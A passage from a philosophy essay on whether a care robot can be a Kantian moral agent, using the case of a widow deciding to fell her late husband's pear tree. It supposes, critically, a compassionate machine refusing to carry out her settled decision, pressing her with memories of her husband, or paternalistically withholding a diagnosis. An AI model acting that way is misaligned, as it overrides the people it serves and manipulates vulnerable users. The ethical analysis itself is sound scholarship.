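This defence makes it easier for a machine to do without sympathy. If sympathy matters because it detects need, anything that detects need equally well can replace it. A robot might notice, for example, that Ruth has not eaten breakfast in the kitchen since her son first mentioned the tree.

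But people who value sympathy may feel that the defence has given up what they cared about. Baron and Fahmy themselves suspect that something is missing in a person who has hardly any sympathetic feelings, and perhaps also in one who can shut them off as easily as Kant seems to want. *Compassionate and Cognitively Diverse* replies that life without such feelings would be poorer, but that the loss isn't a moral one. That may be fair to the person who lacks the feelings. It is less comforting for Ruth if she wants someone who is sorry, and better detection would not supply that response.

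### Does worse suffering count for more?

An agent that knows who is suffering must still decide how much each person's suffering counts. Lindner and Bentzen's program only counted beneficiaries, so it would let Bob finish his lunch while Alice drowned, though a full Kantian agent ought to do better.

Kant says that everyone has a duty to promote the happiness of others "in need". Baron and Fahmy read this as covering more than serious distress. Kant uses two German expressions that are both translated as "in need", one for poverty and one for need of many kinds, and he doesn't seem to care about the difference. He also describes the duty as making other people's ends my own, so it covers help with personal projects as well as help in an emergency.

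This makes Kant more generous, but it also makes the problem of weight harder. The same duty now covers helping a drowning woman and helping an amateur violinist who needs a pianist. Kant says that the duty has "a latitude for doing more or doing less", and that how much I should sacrifice depends largely on "true needs". But he means the helper's needs, and he doesn't give a matching measure for the needs of the person being helped.

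Interpreters disagree about how much freedom this leaves. In a passage that Baron and Fahmy call obscure, Kant warns that a wide duty doesn't permit exceptions to the maxim, and that we may only limit one maxim of duty by another, such as love of one's neighbour in general by love of one's parents. On the strictest reading, I may pass up a chance to help only in order to do something else that falls under a duty. Vogt similarly holds that the helper's own talents and aspirations limit what she owes to others only because she has duties concerning those talents and aspirations. On a looser reading, I may do less for strangers while I look after my parents, as long as I don't give up helping strangers altogether.

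Even the strict reading doesn't rule out neglect. Under it, enjoying his lunch doesn't excuse Bob from helping Alice. But if he is practising the violin, he is acting on a duty to develop his talents, and Baron and Fahmy explain that what he does instead of helping needn't be comparable in importance to the help he withholds. Taken literally, the rule would let Bob keep practising while Alice drowned.

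No Kantian wants this result, and one of several ways to avoid it is to ask what it means to have an end. Baron and Fahmy say that someone who helps only when it is very easy hasn't really made others' happiness their end. By the same reasoning, Bob, who would rather practise than save Alice's life when she is next to him, plainly doesn't have her happiness among his ends. The argument works well for Bob because his attitude is extreme, but it is less useful for someone who gives generously to an opera company and nothing to a food bank, since that person clearly does care about other people's happiness.

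Karen Stohr argues that beneficence includes two duties: the familiar wide duty to help people achieve their ends, and a strict duty never to be indifferent to people as having ends. We don't always have to help, but we must when helping is the only way to avoid indifference. Bob can refuse a neighbour a lift to the shops without treating her as if she didn't matter, but he can't refuse to help Alice without treating her that way.

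Herman argues that some needs come first because a person can't go on setting and pursuing ends at all unless they are met. A helper may refuse to meet them only if something equally basic of her own is at risk. This does give greater weight to worse need, and for a Kantian reason, since death or agony destroys the capacity that the humanity formula protects. Of the three answers, this is the best for a programmer, who could put such needs ahead of all others. However, the priority depends on how much a misfortune interferes with someone's agency, which may differ from how much it hurts. Ruth's grief leaves her able to plan her week and pay her bills, so it wouldn't get priority however bad it was.

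Baron and Fahmy would probably not want a complete ranking. They think we should consider what people need, what we can do and how our help will affect them, and they don't fault Kant for refusing to give exact rules, since moral agents have to think for themselves. That is reasonable advice for adults with decades of practice, but someone building a robot still has to decide what it will do when two people call for it at once.

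Kant allows people latitude in helping others because helping means sacrificing some of their own welfare, and nobody could will a law that required people to give up their true needs. If a robot has no welfare to sacrifice, this reason for latitude doesn't apply, and its duty to help may be stricter than a person's. But Kant's argument from universal law for the duty to help also depends on the helper's needs. A robot that needed nothing from anyone could will a world in which nobody helped anyone, so its duty would have to rest on the humanity formula.

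### A machine designed to respond to suffering

A designer could build in a concern for suffering directly, rather than derive it from a principle about rational beings. Graves and Compson (2024), in *Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being*, propose this for healthcare, especially dementia and palliative care. They want the relief of suffering to be an explicit aim, whereas existing designs pursue it through proxies. They define suffering as the distress that comes with the "actual or threatened loss of some aspect of one's self", and the self includes a person's material, social and spiritual life as well as the body.

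They take five elements of compassion from the psychologist Clara Strauss and colleagues and ask which of them a machine could have.

- **Recognising suffering.** Programs can already infer feelings from faces, voices and posture, though they often need context to interpret them. Graves and Compson think that recognising suffering would take much more work, but not obviously more than self-driving cars did.
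- **Understanding that suffering is universal.** This should stop the machine from relieving one person by greatly increasing the suffering of others.
- **Feeling for the person in distress.** Some researchers think a machine needs at least a stand-in for suffering of its own, or it will behave like a sociopath.
- **Tolerating uncomfortable feelings.** A machine that resonated with human distress would have to bear it well enough to be of use.
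- **Acting, or being motivated to act.** A designer could treat this as the fundamental element, so that the machine detects suffering and acts to relieve it whether or not it feels anything.

If the designer makes motivation fundamental, the result resembles Kant's cold helper with a good detector added. Some evidence suggests that patients would value such a helper. Graves and Compson cite a study of what patients take as signs that a doctor cares. Patients most often mentioned listening and paying attention, then arranging tests and following up. Body language and empathy came sixth out of seven. Graves and Compson also report that some elderly patients in Japan prefer care from robots because they don't feel obliged to give anything in return. This might have appealed to Kant, who worried a lot about putting people in one's debt.

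The proposal has a clear advantage over the formal tests because Jan's agony would change what a compassionate machine does, whereas it changed nothing in Olson's logic. But no such machine exists yet, and Graves and Compson acknowledge that developers lack both a definition of compassion precise enough to build from and a platform for testing the results.

A machine that recognises emotions well can also use them to manipulate people, and one that imitates sympathy may deceive them. Patients may confide more in a machine that seems kind, which puts their privacy at risk. Graves and Compson repeat Angeliki Kerasidou's warning that medical AI could become a new form of paternalism, by algorithms instead of doctors. They want systems that ask about each patient's values and adjust to them, and they agree with critics that leaving the care of the elderly to robots alone would be dystopian.

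Paternalism is the most serious of these dangers, because a machine whose purpose is to relieve suffering has a reason to override people's choices when those choices will make them suffer. It could keep a frightening diagnosis from a patient, or tell Mr. Smith that he must exercise to save his robot from the junkyard. Graves and Compson say that their machine must also respect autonomy, but that requirement doesn't follow from compassion, whereas a Kantian machine has it from the start.

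### Ruth's reluctant agreement

In version B, Ruth knows that her son wants the tree cut down, and she has reluctantly agreed in order to please him. The compassionate machine is good at recognizing what is at stake. Her husband planted the tree, so she may well experience its removal as the loss of part of herself, which is how Graves and Compson define suffering.

What the machine would do next is harder to predict. It might refuse to book the tree surgeon, although Ruth has made her decision. It might remind her of her husband until she changed her mind, which would be a cruel use of what it knows. Or it might notice that she cries whenever she looks out of the kitchen window and conclude that the tree should go as soon as possible. The machine can't tell from a measure of distress whether Ruth wants to be rid of her grief or to keep it because it is what she has left of the marriage.

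A full Kantian agent would have to ask her. It must promote her happiness as she understands it, and her wish to please her son conflicts with her wish to keep the tree. Her "yes" gives the robot permission to go ahead, but her reluctance is a reason to look for a way to satisfy both wishes, such as pruning the tree hard enough to let in the light.

But the duty's latitude is a problem here too, because Kant's principle doesn't require the robot to help Ruth with the tree in particular. It could let her lose the tree without saying anything and promote her happiness by cooking her favourite soup. Stohr's duty not to be indifferent would probably rule that out, because a helper who has noticed a widow's reluctance and is about to do something irreversible to her tree can hardly say nothing and still claim to care about her ends. The robot has to notice the reluctance first, though, which requires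 the kind of detector that Graves and Compson describe.

The two designs can therefore complement each other. The detector would alert the Kantian robot that there is something to ask about, and Kant's rule would prevent the robot from using what it learns to steer Ruth. If she says yes again after they have talked, the robot should book the tree surgeon. It might also offer to save a few shoots for grafting.

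## Whether a machine without feelings can be a Kantian agent

Anyone who says a Kantian machine would be blind to suffering assumes that a machine can be a Kantian agent. Several philosophers disagree, because they think a machine that feels nothing could at most give the answers a Kantian would give.

Kant's example of a cold man who helps others without sympathy doesn't show that a machine without feelings could be a Kantian agent. Kant thinks the man still feels respect for the moral law, which an unfeeling machine couldn't.

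### Schönecker's argument from moral feelings

Dieter Schönecker makes the fullest case against artificial Kantian agents in Kim and Schönecker's collection *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He thinks a Kantian could settle the matter quickly by pointing out that practical reason is free and computers are not, but he prefers an often overlooked argument about feeling.

1. Practical reason is the power to know what is good and to will it.
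2. Beings like us don't automatically do what is good, so for us the moral law is a command.
3. Such beings know that the command binds them through a feeling, which is respect for the law.
4. Computers have no feelings, so they have no respect for the law.
5. A computer therefore can't grasp that the moral law is binding.
6. It follows that a computer has no practical reason, so practical reason cannot be artificial.

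In Schönecker's view, we work out what to do by reason rather than feeling, for instance by testing whether everyone could act on our maxim, but the feeling of respect is how we recognize that we really must do it. A student might correctly explain in an exam why a false promise fails the universal law test and then make one anyway, without feeling bound by the answer. Schönecker thinks a computer can likewise run the test but can't recognize that it must act on the result.

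Kant held that nobody can derive the authority of the moral law from anything more basic. He called our consciousness of the law a "fact of reason", and Schönecker thinks we have this consciousness through respect. A footnote in the *Groundwork* supports him, since Kant writes there that he recognises with respect whatever he immediately recognises as a law for himself.

The *Metaphysics of Morals* gives feeling an even larger role. Kant lists four dispositions that make the mind receptive to duty:

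- moral feeling, the pleasure or displeasure we take in knowing that we have kept or broken the moral law;
- conscience;
- love of human beings;
- respect for oneself.

Nobody has a duty to acquire these, because a being that lacked them could not be bound by duty. Kant says that a person with no moral feeling would be morally dead. The duty to cultivate sympathy is separate, since it applies only to someone who can already recognise a duty.

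### Does one have to feel the law to know that it binds?

Ware observes in *Kant on Moral Sensibility and Moral Motivation* that Kant repeatedly traces moral motivation to a feeling of respect but insists just as firmly that acting from respect is simply recognising the moral law's value and authority. Kant also describes respect as an effect that the law has on us. If the recognition comes first and the feeling follows, another kind of being might have the recognition without the feeling.

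The list of four dispositions doesn't settle this. *Kant on Moral Feeling and Respect* points out that Kant elsewhere treats moral feeling and respect as the same thing, but the list has them as separate entries. The respect it lists is respect for oneself, not for the law. So the list is good evidence that Kant thought a being without any feelings couldn't have duties, but weaker evidence that we learn of the law's authority through respect in particular.

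Ordinary experience also casts doubt on Schönecker's view, since someone with severe depression may feel nothing about a promise and still know that she has to keep it. Schönecker could answer that she remembers what obligation felt like, while a computer has no such memory. That is a fair reply, but it makes feeling the way people learn that the law is binding, not part of what they know. A machine might then learn it in some other way.

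### Do computers feel?

Schönecker uses the philosopher Frank Jackson's "knowledge argument" to argue that computers don't feel. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red, so her physical knowledge was incomplete. Schönecker concludes that we could know every physical and functional fact about a mental state and still not know what it is like to be in it. He says that we can know everything about a computer's parts and how they work, and that there is nothing it is like to be a computer.

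The last claim doesn't follow from the story about Mary. She could study every neuron in Ruth's brain without learning what Ruth's grief is like, even though Ruth is grieving. If complete physical knowledge can leave out a feeling that exists, then finding no feelings in a computer's circuits is no evidence that the computer has none. Many philosophers also reject the knowledge argument, as Jackson himself later did. A common reply is that Mary only gets to know an old fact in a new way.

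Schönecker's argument from probability is better. He concedes that if minds evolved out of unconscious matter, a computer could in principle come to have one. But he thinks this very unlikely, because a computer is so primitive compared with even a single living cell that we have no more reason to credit it with a mind than to credit a sewing machine with one. That comparison hardly fits today's large neural networks, though their size doesn't show that they feel anything.

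Schönecker adds that even a computer with feelings could not have respect for the moral law, because this feeling comes from reason, and Kant doesn't regard reason as part of nature. But human brains are part of nature, and reason somehow still produces respect in humans. A Kantian who accepts this needs a further argument to show that reason could never do the same in a machine.

Schönecker is more open to the idea that computers think than that they feel. He suspects that a computer's control unit might think in a sense, by combining pieces of information, without any self that does the thinking, whereas pain requires someone to feel it.

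### Creatures that act like us and feel nothing

Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no conscious experience. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) applies the idea to ethics. Moral zombies would give to charity, protect vulnerable people, and insult and betray each other just as we do, but would never feel empathy or guilt. She thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some of the tasks they take over from us.

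Véliz argues that such creatures can't be moral agents, mainly because they can't act for moral reasons. If a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, she argues, the person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, which has no desires and doesn't know what aching arms feel like. It is only following an instruction. If a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, the zombie may move, but it is doubtful that it moves for that reason.

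An agent can sympathise with a kind of pain it has never felt. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour, because any experience of pain gives them a start. Véliz says that for a machine with no such experience, values can only be "items on a list", perhaps with a number for how much each one matters. The table in Lindner and Bentzen's humanity program fits this description.

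If Véliz is right, Moor's scale of ethical machines has one grade too many, because nothing could be an explicit ethical agent without also being a full one. Her argument also has a practical side. When an algorithm steers poor people towards worthless degrees, the people who designed and deployed it should answer for the harm. She fears that they will escape blame if we treat the algorithm as a moral agent. Punishing the algorithm would achieve nothing, since it values nothing we could take away.

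A Kantian can accept much of this, but not the account of motivation it rests on. Véliz calls her view Humean, after David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move us to act without passions. Kant thought that pure reason can move us by producing a feeling of its own. A being that felt respect for the moral law but had never felt pain or pleasure might therefore meet Schönecker's conditions for moral agency, but it would not meet Véliz's.

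One of Véliz's supporting points is that you can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and can only program it. This is out of date, because people now argue with language models in plain English and the models often change their answers as a result. She could still deny that the reasons matter to the model, but its behaviour no longer makes it obvious that they don't.

### Can reason do the work alone?

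Neely thinks Kant's ethics suits AI because it depends on reason alone. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, she places machines on a spectrum from toasters, which have neither interests nor rationality, to "true AIs", which would have interests and could rationally evaluate moral situations. She believes true AIs could be moral agents. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, two of her co-authors, think an ethical robot is better off without emotions, because emotions carry people away. But they require the robot to recognise the emotions of the people it deals with.

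Schönecker's account partly supports Neely, since he agrees that we know our duties through reason. Neely could add that in seeing that its plan fails the test, a rational being sees a reason to give it up and doesn't also need a feeling. That seems possible, but a program can print "impermissible" without treating the result as a reason for anything, so a defender of Neely's view has to explain what more a rational machine would do.

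Companies might be agents that reason without feeling. A company isn't conscious, yet we expect it to keep its promises and blame it when it doesn't. It can adopt a policy for a purpose, consider whether every company could act on that policy, and drop it if they couldn't. On this argument, a company meets the conditions for Kantian agency without having any experiences.

A company's conclusions may even differ from those of most of its directors. Suppose a firm owes compensation only if it was careless and its conduct caused the damage. One of its three directors believes both. Another believes the firm was careless but didn't cause the damage, and the third believes it caused the damage but wasn't careless. If they vote on each question separately, two of the three will say the firm was careless, and two will say it caused the damage. The firm therefore concludes that it must pay, although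 two of the three directors think it owes nothing.

The example shows that a group can reason in a way that none of its members does. It gives weaker support to the idea that an unfeeling machine can be a Kantian agent, because the directors have feelings. They can be ashamed of a broken promise, and that may be why the firm takes its conclusion seriously. A robot that works alone has no members who could feel bound by duty on its behalf.

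### Whose law does the machine follow?

Some critics object that machines lack the freedom Kantian agency requires, whether or not they have feelings. For Kant, an autonomous agent gives itself the moral law, but a machine gets its rules from a programmer. Fedotova (2023), in *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent*, concludes that an AI does not act morally and freely if something or someone else determines what it does. Benossi and Bernecker (2022), in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, likewise argue that robots cannot meet Kant's standards for moral agency.

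Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, add that programmers choose rules that will make users happy, so the machine is at best like Kant's shopkeeper, who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. They also argue that encoding the categorical imperative turns it into a hypothetical one, because programs follow if–then rules to reach goals. A hypothetical imperative tells you what to do if you want a certain result.

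This last argument rests on a confusion between two kinds of "if". The rule "If a maxim fails the test, don't act on it" depends on a fact about the maxim, not on what anyone wants. "If you have made a promise, keep it" has the same form, and Kant would hardly call that hypothetical.

The point about pleasing users is more serious, but a programmer's motive for installing a principle needn't become the machine's motive for following it. Parents may teach their daughter to be honest so that she will succeed, and she may later stay honest even when she loses a job for it. She learned the principle from them, but she now sees for herself that it is right. The critics need to show that a machine could never do the same.

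Kantians can't show that a machine isn't free just by pointing out that computers obey the laws of physics. Kant thought that if we knew enough about a person's character and circumstances, we could predict his behaviour as reliably as an eclipse. He believed that people are still free, because they also belong to a world beyond the one we observe. He also believed that we discover our freedom through our awareness of duty. So a Kantian who denies that a machine is free must first show that it isn't aware of any duty, which is what Schönecker was trying to prove.

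Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, think that the machine lacks an inner struggle. In their view, a Kantian agent feels the pull of its inclinations but chooses to follow the moral law instead. A machine has no inclinations to overcome, so they deny that it has a will. Powers sees this lack of inclinations as an advantage, because his machine would never suffer from weakness of will.

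### Is a perfect machine like an angel?

Kant described a holy will, such as God's, which does right without struggle because it has no desires that conflict with the moral law. As Manna and Nath note, Kant says that no imperatives apply to such a will and that the word "ought" is out of place. So struggle must be necessary for having duties but not for being good. If Chakraborty and Bhuyan made struggle a condition of having a will, that condition would rule out God as well as the robot.

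Holy wills are also a problem for Schönecker's argument, which applies only to beings that can be tempted. A holy being knows what is good without feeling the law as a constraint, so practical reason doesn't always require respect. Schönecker replies that a holy being at least has a will, while a computer has none, because willing is always directed at something and a computer's states aren't about anything. He admits that philosophers dispute this, and that it is hard to explain how a holy will acts for the sake of the law without moral feelings. Even if his reply is right, the computer is ruled out because it has no will, whether or not it has feelings.

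Bojanowski rejects the view that a perfect AI would be holy, after making the best case he can for it. He argues that even when we do wrong, we are aware of breaking the moral law. We know that not everyone could act as we are acting, and we feel a humiliating pain. An AI has neither this knowledge nor this pain. It works from statistical patterns, and its trainers have conditioned it, like Pavlov's dog, to do what *they* think everyone could do.

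Bojanowski calls such a machine a "shmoral" agent, one with a substitute for morality. Schönecker would allow that a computer can act in accordance with duty, though not from duty, but Bojanowski denies that it can do either. He also thinks a holy being recognises the moral law as a norm, although it never feels obliged to follow it, whereas the common view is that the law merely describes how such a being behaves. On his view, a machine that never breaks the law is therefore not holy, because it doesn't recognise the law as a norm.

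The remark about statistical patterns applies to neural networks but not to Singh's theorem prover, which does check whether a maxim would still work if everyone adopted it. Bojanowski could reply that Singh understands why that matters but the program does not.

### Would it be wrong to build one?

Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that anyone who built a free and rational machine would violate Kant's ethics. White presents this as a dilemma in *Autonomous Reboot*. A machine that isn't free isn't a Kantian agent, but a free one must be able to do wrong, and it has dignity and a claim to the same rights as human beings. But people who build ethical machines want reliable tools. Making a free being to serve as a tool would treat it merely as a means, which the humanity test forbids.

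Tonkens's objection depends largely on the claim that the builder of a Kantian machine treats it merely as a means. Farmers have often had children partly for help with the harvest, and many also loved those children and let them leave home. The builder could similarly let the machine refuse work and choose its own projects. This would answer the objection, but few people would buy a care robot that might stop providing care.

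White agrees that a true Kantian machine would have to be capable of acting wrongly, and that most builders don't want one. But he argues that Kant's ethics requires us to create fully autonomous machines and to accept the right kind as members of the moral community, with rights. He compares engineers to parents, who are responsible for how they raise their children and for what their children do. The comparison better supports the claim that we may create such machines than the claim that we must, since most people don't think anyone has a duty to have children.

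Tonkens's objection doesn't apply to a machine that only imitates a moral agent. Bojanowski says that even a perfect AI has no dignity, so we may use it merely as a means. A builder may therefore make such a machine as a tool, provided nobody mistakes it for an agent.

### A tool that runs Kantian tests

These arguments don't rule out a machine that runs the tests. Schönecker himself thinks a machine could apply the universal law test, at least if "contradiction" means logical contradiction. The Andersons want no more than this from an ethical robot, and are glad that its designers would take the blame for what it does. Sanwoolu also distinguishes acting in line with moral principles from being a moral agent.

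If "agent" means what Kant meant by it, the critics may well be right that no machine so far is a Kantian agent. But Ruth's robot still has to respond when her son asks it to have the pear tree cut down, and a missing input or weight can make it respond badly whether or not it is an agent.

Giving the robot the feeling Schönecker requires, respect for the moral law, wouldn't correct these faults, because that feeling isn't about Ruth. A robot that felt it deeply would be anxious to do its duty, but might still not know that the tree reminds Ruth of her husband.

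A moral zombie would not have this trouble, because by definition it behaves just as a person would. One that behaved like a kind neighbour would notice Ruth's reluctance and talk to her about it, while feeling nothing. Véliz doubts that real machines will ever behave this well, because programmers have to give them substitutes for moral reasons. For example, a rule against making people cry would stop a machine from giving a child a vaccination she needs. But a nurse who followed that rule would also withhold the vaccination, however much she felt for the child.

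Feeling matters more if Ruth wants someone to be sorry with her. Neither a tool nor a zombie can be sorry, even if it says it is. The Andersons think it wrong to deceive vulnerable people into believing that a robot has feelings for them, so the robot shouldn't pretend to be sorry. It could offer to call one of her friends instead.

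## Family, friendship and other personal relationships

A friend could give Ruth something the robot can't, partly because the friend knew her husband and has known Ruth for years. What makes such a friendship good belongs to the two women together. They trust each other and notice how the other is doing. Each can depend on the other without shame, and they know how to make up after one of them says something hurtful.

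Kant's tests apply to one agent's conduct at a time. Suppose Ruth's son always asks before he changes anything in her house, and Ruth always agrees to small requests to please him. Both maxims pass the universal law test, and neither person is using the other merely as a means. But if they both act this way for ten years, the combination will keep him from ever learning what she wants, and she may come to feel that the house isn't hers.

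A Kantian can reply that the son should adopt a better maxim, such as finding out what his mother really thinks. He should, but he would first have to notice that she always says yes.

### Gilligan's two voices

The psychologist Carol Gilligan made a complaint of this kind famous in *In a Different Voice* (1982). Her colleague Lawrence Kohlberg had ranked moral reasoning in stages, with principles of justice at the top. In one of his test stories, Heinz can't afford a drug that would save his dying wife, and the question is whether he should steal it. Jake, an eleven-year-old, says yes, because a life is worth more than money. Amy, also eleven, says Heinz shouldn't steal the drug but his wife shouldn't die either. She reasons that if he went to prison, his wife might fall ill again with nobody to help her, so the couple should talk it over and find another way to get the money.

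Kohlberg's scale put Amy about a stage below Jake, but Gilligan thought Amy was answering a different question. Jake considers whether Heinz may steal, while Amy considers how Heinz can meet his wife's need without damaging the relationships she relies on. Gilligan says that in Amy's way of thinking, moral problems arise from "conflicting responsibilities rather than from competing rights" (quoted in Tronto, 1987, *Beyond Gender Difference to a Theory of Care*). *Moral orientation and moral development* (Gilligan, 1987) compares the two perspectives to a drawing that can be seen as either a vase or two faces. Even people who have seen both usually find one more compelling.

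Gilligan also found the care perspective mainly among women, but the evidence for that claim is weaker. Lawrence Walker reviewed 61 studies using Kohlberg's method. According to *From ethics of care to psychology of care*, he found no general difference between the sexes, and where men did score higher, they were also better educated. Gilligan answered that a test of reasoning about justice can't show who reasons in terms of care.

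Jaffee and Hyde (2000), in *Gender differences in moral orientation*, combined studies of care and justice reasoning. Women scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than men on care reasoning, and men scored 0.19 higher than women on justice reasoning. If the scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen woman would show more care reasoning than a randomly chosen man about 58% of the time. Jaffee and Hyde saw no strong support for the idea that mainly women use care reasoning and mainly men use justice reasoning.

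*Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2026) also found that women scored modestly higher on care, in samples of 1,659 people in Britain and about 830 in the United States. But its questionnaire measures concern about suffering and harm, which someone could have without thinking much about relationships.

None of this affects the philosophical point, since Amy's answer would be just as good or bad if Jake had given it. Gilligan (2014), in *Moral Injury and the Ethic of Care*, calls the different voice "simply, a human voice". Tronto had already urged feminists to stop defending care as women's morality and instead examine whether it is adequate as a moral theory.

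Tronto also suggests that people may speak in the voice of care because they are in a subordinate position. She quotes Gilligan's description of women who hesitated to take a stand because they depended on men for protection and support. If Tronto is right, some of what sounds like care is caution, which matters in Ruth's case because she depends on her son.

### Noddings and Held on caring relations

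Nel Noddings, in *Caring* (1984), starts from the relation between a person who cares and a person who receives the care. The carer gives the other her full attention, which Noddings calls engrossment, and for a time puts her energy into the other's projects. The relation is complete only when the other person responds, as a baby does by smiling. So a carer can try hard and still fail, whereas Kant thinks that a good will is good whatever comes of it. Noddings also reverses Kant's ranking of motives by valuing care that comes naturally above care from duty. A tired parent falls back on duty, helped by memories of caring and being cared for.

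In that book, Noddings accepted the uncomfortable consequence that she had no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because she couldn't complete the relation without abandoning people she was already obliged to care for. Kant's wide duty to help extends to those children.

In *The Ethics of Care* (2006), Virginia Held makes more room for strangers by fitting justice into a wider framework of care. She treats care as both a practice and a value, and wants us to evaluate relations between people, not just their individual characters. A father may have kind intentions even though he and his daughter mistrust each other. Held also says that people in a caring relation act for themselves and the other person together. Two friends planning a holiday together are neither selfish nor altruistic, and Kant's contrast between inclination and duty doesn't describe them well either.

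### Visiting a friend from duty

In *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories* (1976), Stocker imagines that you are in hospital, bored and lonely, when Smith visits you again. You tell him what a good friend he is. He protests that he is only doing his duty, and you gradually realise that he means it. Smith has done the right thing, but he didn't come out of friendship, which is what you had thanked him for.

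Stocker thinks we should be moved to act by what we value, and that modern ethical theories prevent this. If Smith acts on the reason his theory gives him, he isn't acting as a friend, but if he acts from friendship, he is acting for a different reason from the one his theory gives. The argument applies to utilitarians as well as Kantians, since you would be no happier to learn that Smith chose you because you were the easiest patient to cheer up.

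Bernard Williams made a related objection the same year in *Persons, Character and Morality*. A man can save only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. A moral theorist might try to justify his saving her by showing that morality permits it. Williams replies that the wife might have hoped his only thought would be that she was his wife. If he also thought about whether saving her was permissible, he had "one thought too many".

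In both stories the act is right but the response is missing. The patient, though, is disappointed because Smith was supposed to be a friend. Few patients would be hurt if the hospital chaplain said he was visiting out of duty. Similarly, Ruth might not expect friendship from a care robot if nobody has encouraged her to.

### Duty as a limit on affection

Marcia Baron and Barbara Herman reply that a Kantian needn't always act from duty. In Baron's terms, duty can be a secondary motive. Smith can go to the hospital out of affection, but his commitment to morality would keep him at home if going meant leaving his small child alone. Herman similarly describes duty as a limiting condition on what we do from other motives. The husband can jump into the water thinking only of his wife. His moral commitment shows in what he would refuse to do for her, such as pulling the life jacket off a stranger.

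Baron also suspects that we dislike Smith because we picture him doing the minimum and treating the visit as a chore. A man who visits because he believes friends should stand by each other is also acting from duty, but he seems much more likeable.

This answers Williams well, but a limit only rules out certain actions. Relationships often fail through inattention, even when neither person does anything forbidden. Herman's rules of moral salience might direct people's attention, if they learned the right ones growing up.

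The reply also assumes that the agent feels some affection, which duty then limits. A bare Kantian machine would have the duty without the affection. Its builders could give it the purpose of keeping Ruth well and in touch with the people she loves. A full Kantian agent would already have her happiness as an end, but it would have the same end for every other widow in the street. The robot would stay with Ruth because someone had assigned it to her. That is a good reason for a nurse to stay, but Stocker's patient wanted a friend to have a different reason.

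### Kant on friendship

Kant had more to say about friendship than these debates suggest. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he defines its perfect form as "the union of two persons through equal mutual love and respect". Love draws friends together, while respect keeps them at a proper distance. The balance is easily upset. If I point out your faults out of love, you may feel that I have stopped respecting you.

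Kant most admires the kind of friendship in which two people trust each other enough to reveal their private judgements and feelings. Without it, he says, a person is alone with his thoughts, as if in prison. He considers such friendships rare but real. So the full Kantian agent does have an account of personal relationships, including people's trust in each other and the ways they can hurt each other.

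Respect also protects people from care that smothers them. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the writer Brian Christian's worry that powerful AI systems might look after us in a way that spoils us and makes us passive. The paper treats care as morally neutral, because people can care about bad things or care badly. A Kantian can at least ask whether the care leaves the person receiving it in charge of her own life.

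Kantian respect also protects the person who does the caring. In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), Thomas Hill describes a wife who wears the clothes her husband prefers, moves wherever he wants, and counts her own wishes as less important than his. She is happy and might look like a model of devotion. Hill argues on Kantian grounds that she fails to respect herself, because she doesn't appreciate that she is his moral equal. Noddings's engrossed carer seems less protected against such servility, although Gilligan thought mature care includes care for oneself.

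Kant's account works best for friends who need each other about equally. Ruth and her son have never been in that position. He once needed her to feed him, and now she needs him to drive her to appointments. Kant thinks needing a friend's help endangers the friend's respect, so he admires friends who bear their burdens alone and even hide them from each other, as Ruth may be doing. A robot that took Kant's ideal friend as its model might treat her silence as generosity and do nothing about it. The care ethicists seem right to object, since dependence is a normal part of family life and her son may be hurt to learn, years later, that she didn't trust him with the truth.

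### A detailed model of a few people

Programmers who want a machine to take relationships into account need some way to represent them. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, offer one. They picture a situation as a network. Each node is a person or another being that matters morally, and each edge is a line between two nodes where one can affect the other. The value of a state *s* is:

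U(s) = Σᵥ ψᵥ(sᵥ) + Σ₍ᵤ,ᵥ₎ ψᵤᵥ(sᵤ, sᵥ)

Each ψᵥ is a value for how one individual is doing. Each ψᵤᵥ is a value for a connected pair and depends on the state of both members.

No real agent can calculate this for the whole world into the distant future. It must choose how many nodes and edges to represent, which Kanwal and colleagues call breadth, and how many steps to look ahead, which they call depth. With a fixed amount of computing power, more breadth means less depth. They describe ethical theories as different ways to spend this budget. Care ethics models a small neighbourhood around one agent in detail, looks a moderate number of steps ahead, and adds up only the values for pairs:

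Σₜ γᵗ Σ₍ᵤ,ᵥ₎ ψᵤᵥ(sᵤ(t), sᵥ(t))

Here *t* counts the steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The model of duty ethics keeps the full sum, including the terms for individuals and pairs, but assigns minus infinity to any plan that breaks a rule.

One of the pair terms could record that Ruth's son believes she is content when she isn't, which the humanity program's table can't express. This fact about the two of them could matter after her grief has faded.

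The choice of nodes also matters, because an agent in this model that merges several people into one node must treat them all alike. If a robot's network represented "the family" as a single customer, the robot couldn't choose to speak to Ruth while her son was out.

Kanwal and colleagues use an example from online moderation to show the effect of planning further ahead. Two extremists influence a network that also contains two moderates and a connector who links the groups. A planner that looks two steps ahead punishes the connector along with the extremists. One that looks ten steps ahead punishes only the extremists, because resentment fades slowly and the harm builds up. Resentment in a family can also take a long time to show, so a robot that evaluated only the week of the felling might wrongly conclude that it had gone well.

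Kanwal and colleagues call their versions of the theories caricatures, and care ethicists would have reason to agree. The model assumes that someone already knows the value of each pair's state, but most of caring for two people is finding out what matters between them. The care formula also leaves out the terms for individuals, so unless the programmer defines the pair values carefully, a relationship could score well because one person always gives in. Adding the duty formula's penalty for breaking rules would help.

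The model also explains care for those nearby as a way to save computing power, so a machine with unlimited computing power would have no reason to limit its care to them. But parents would pay special attention to their own children even if they could keep everyone else's children in mind.

### What a role requires

The difference between Smith and the chaplain suggests that the right way to treat someone depends partly on one's role. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, describe relationships by how far people expect each to serve four functions:

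- **care**, or help in response to need with no expectation of return;
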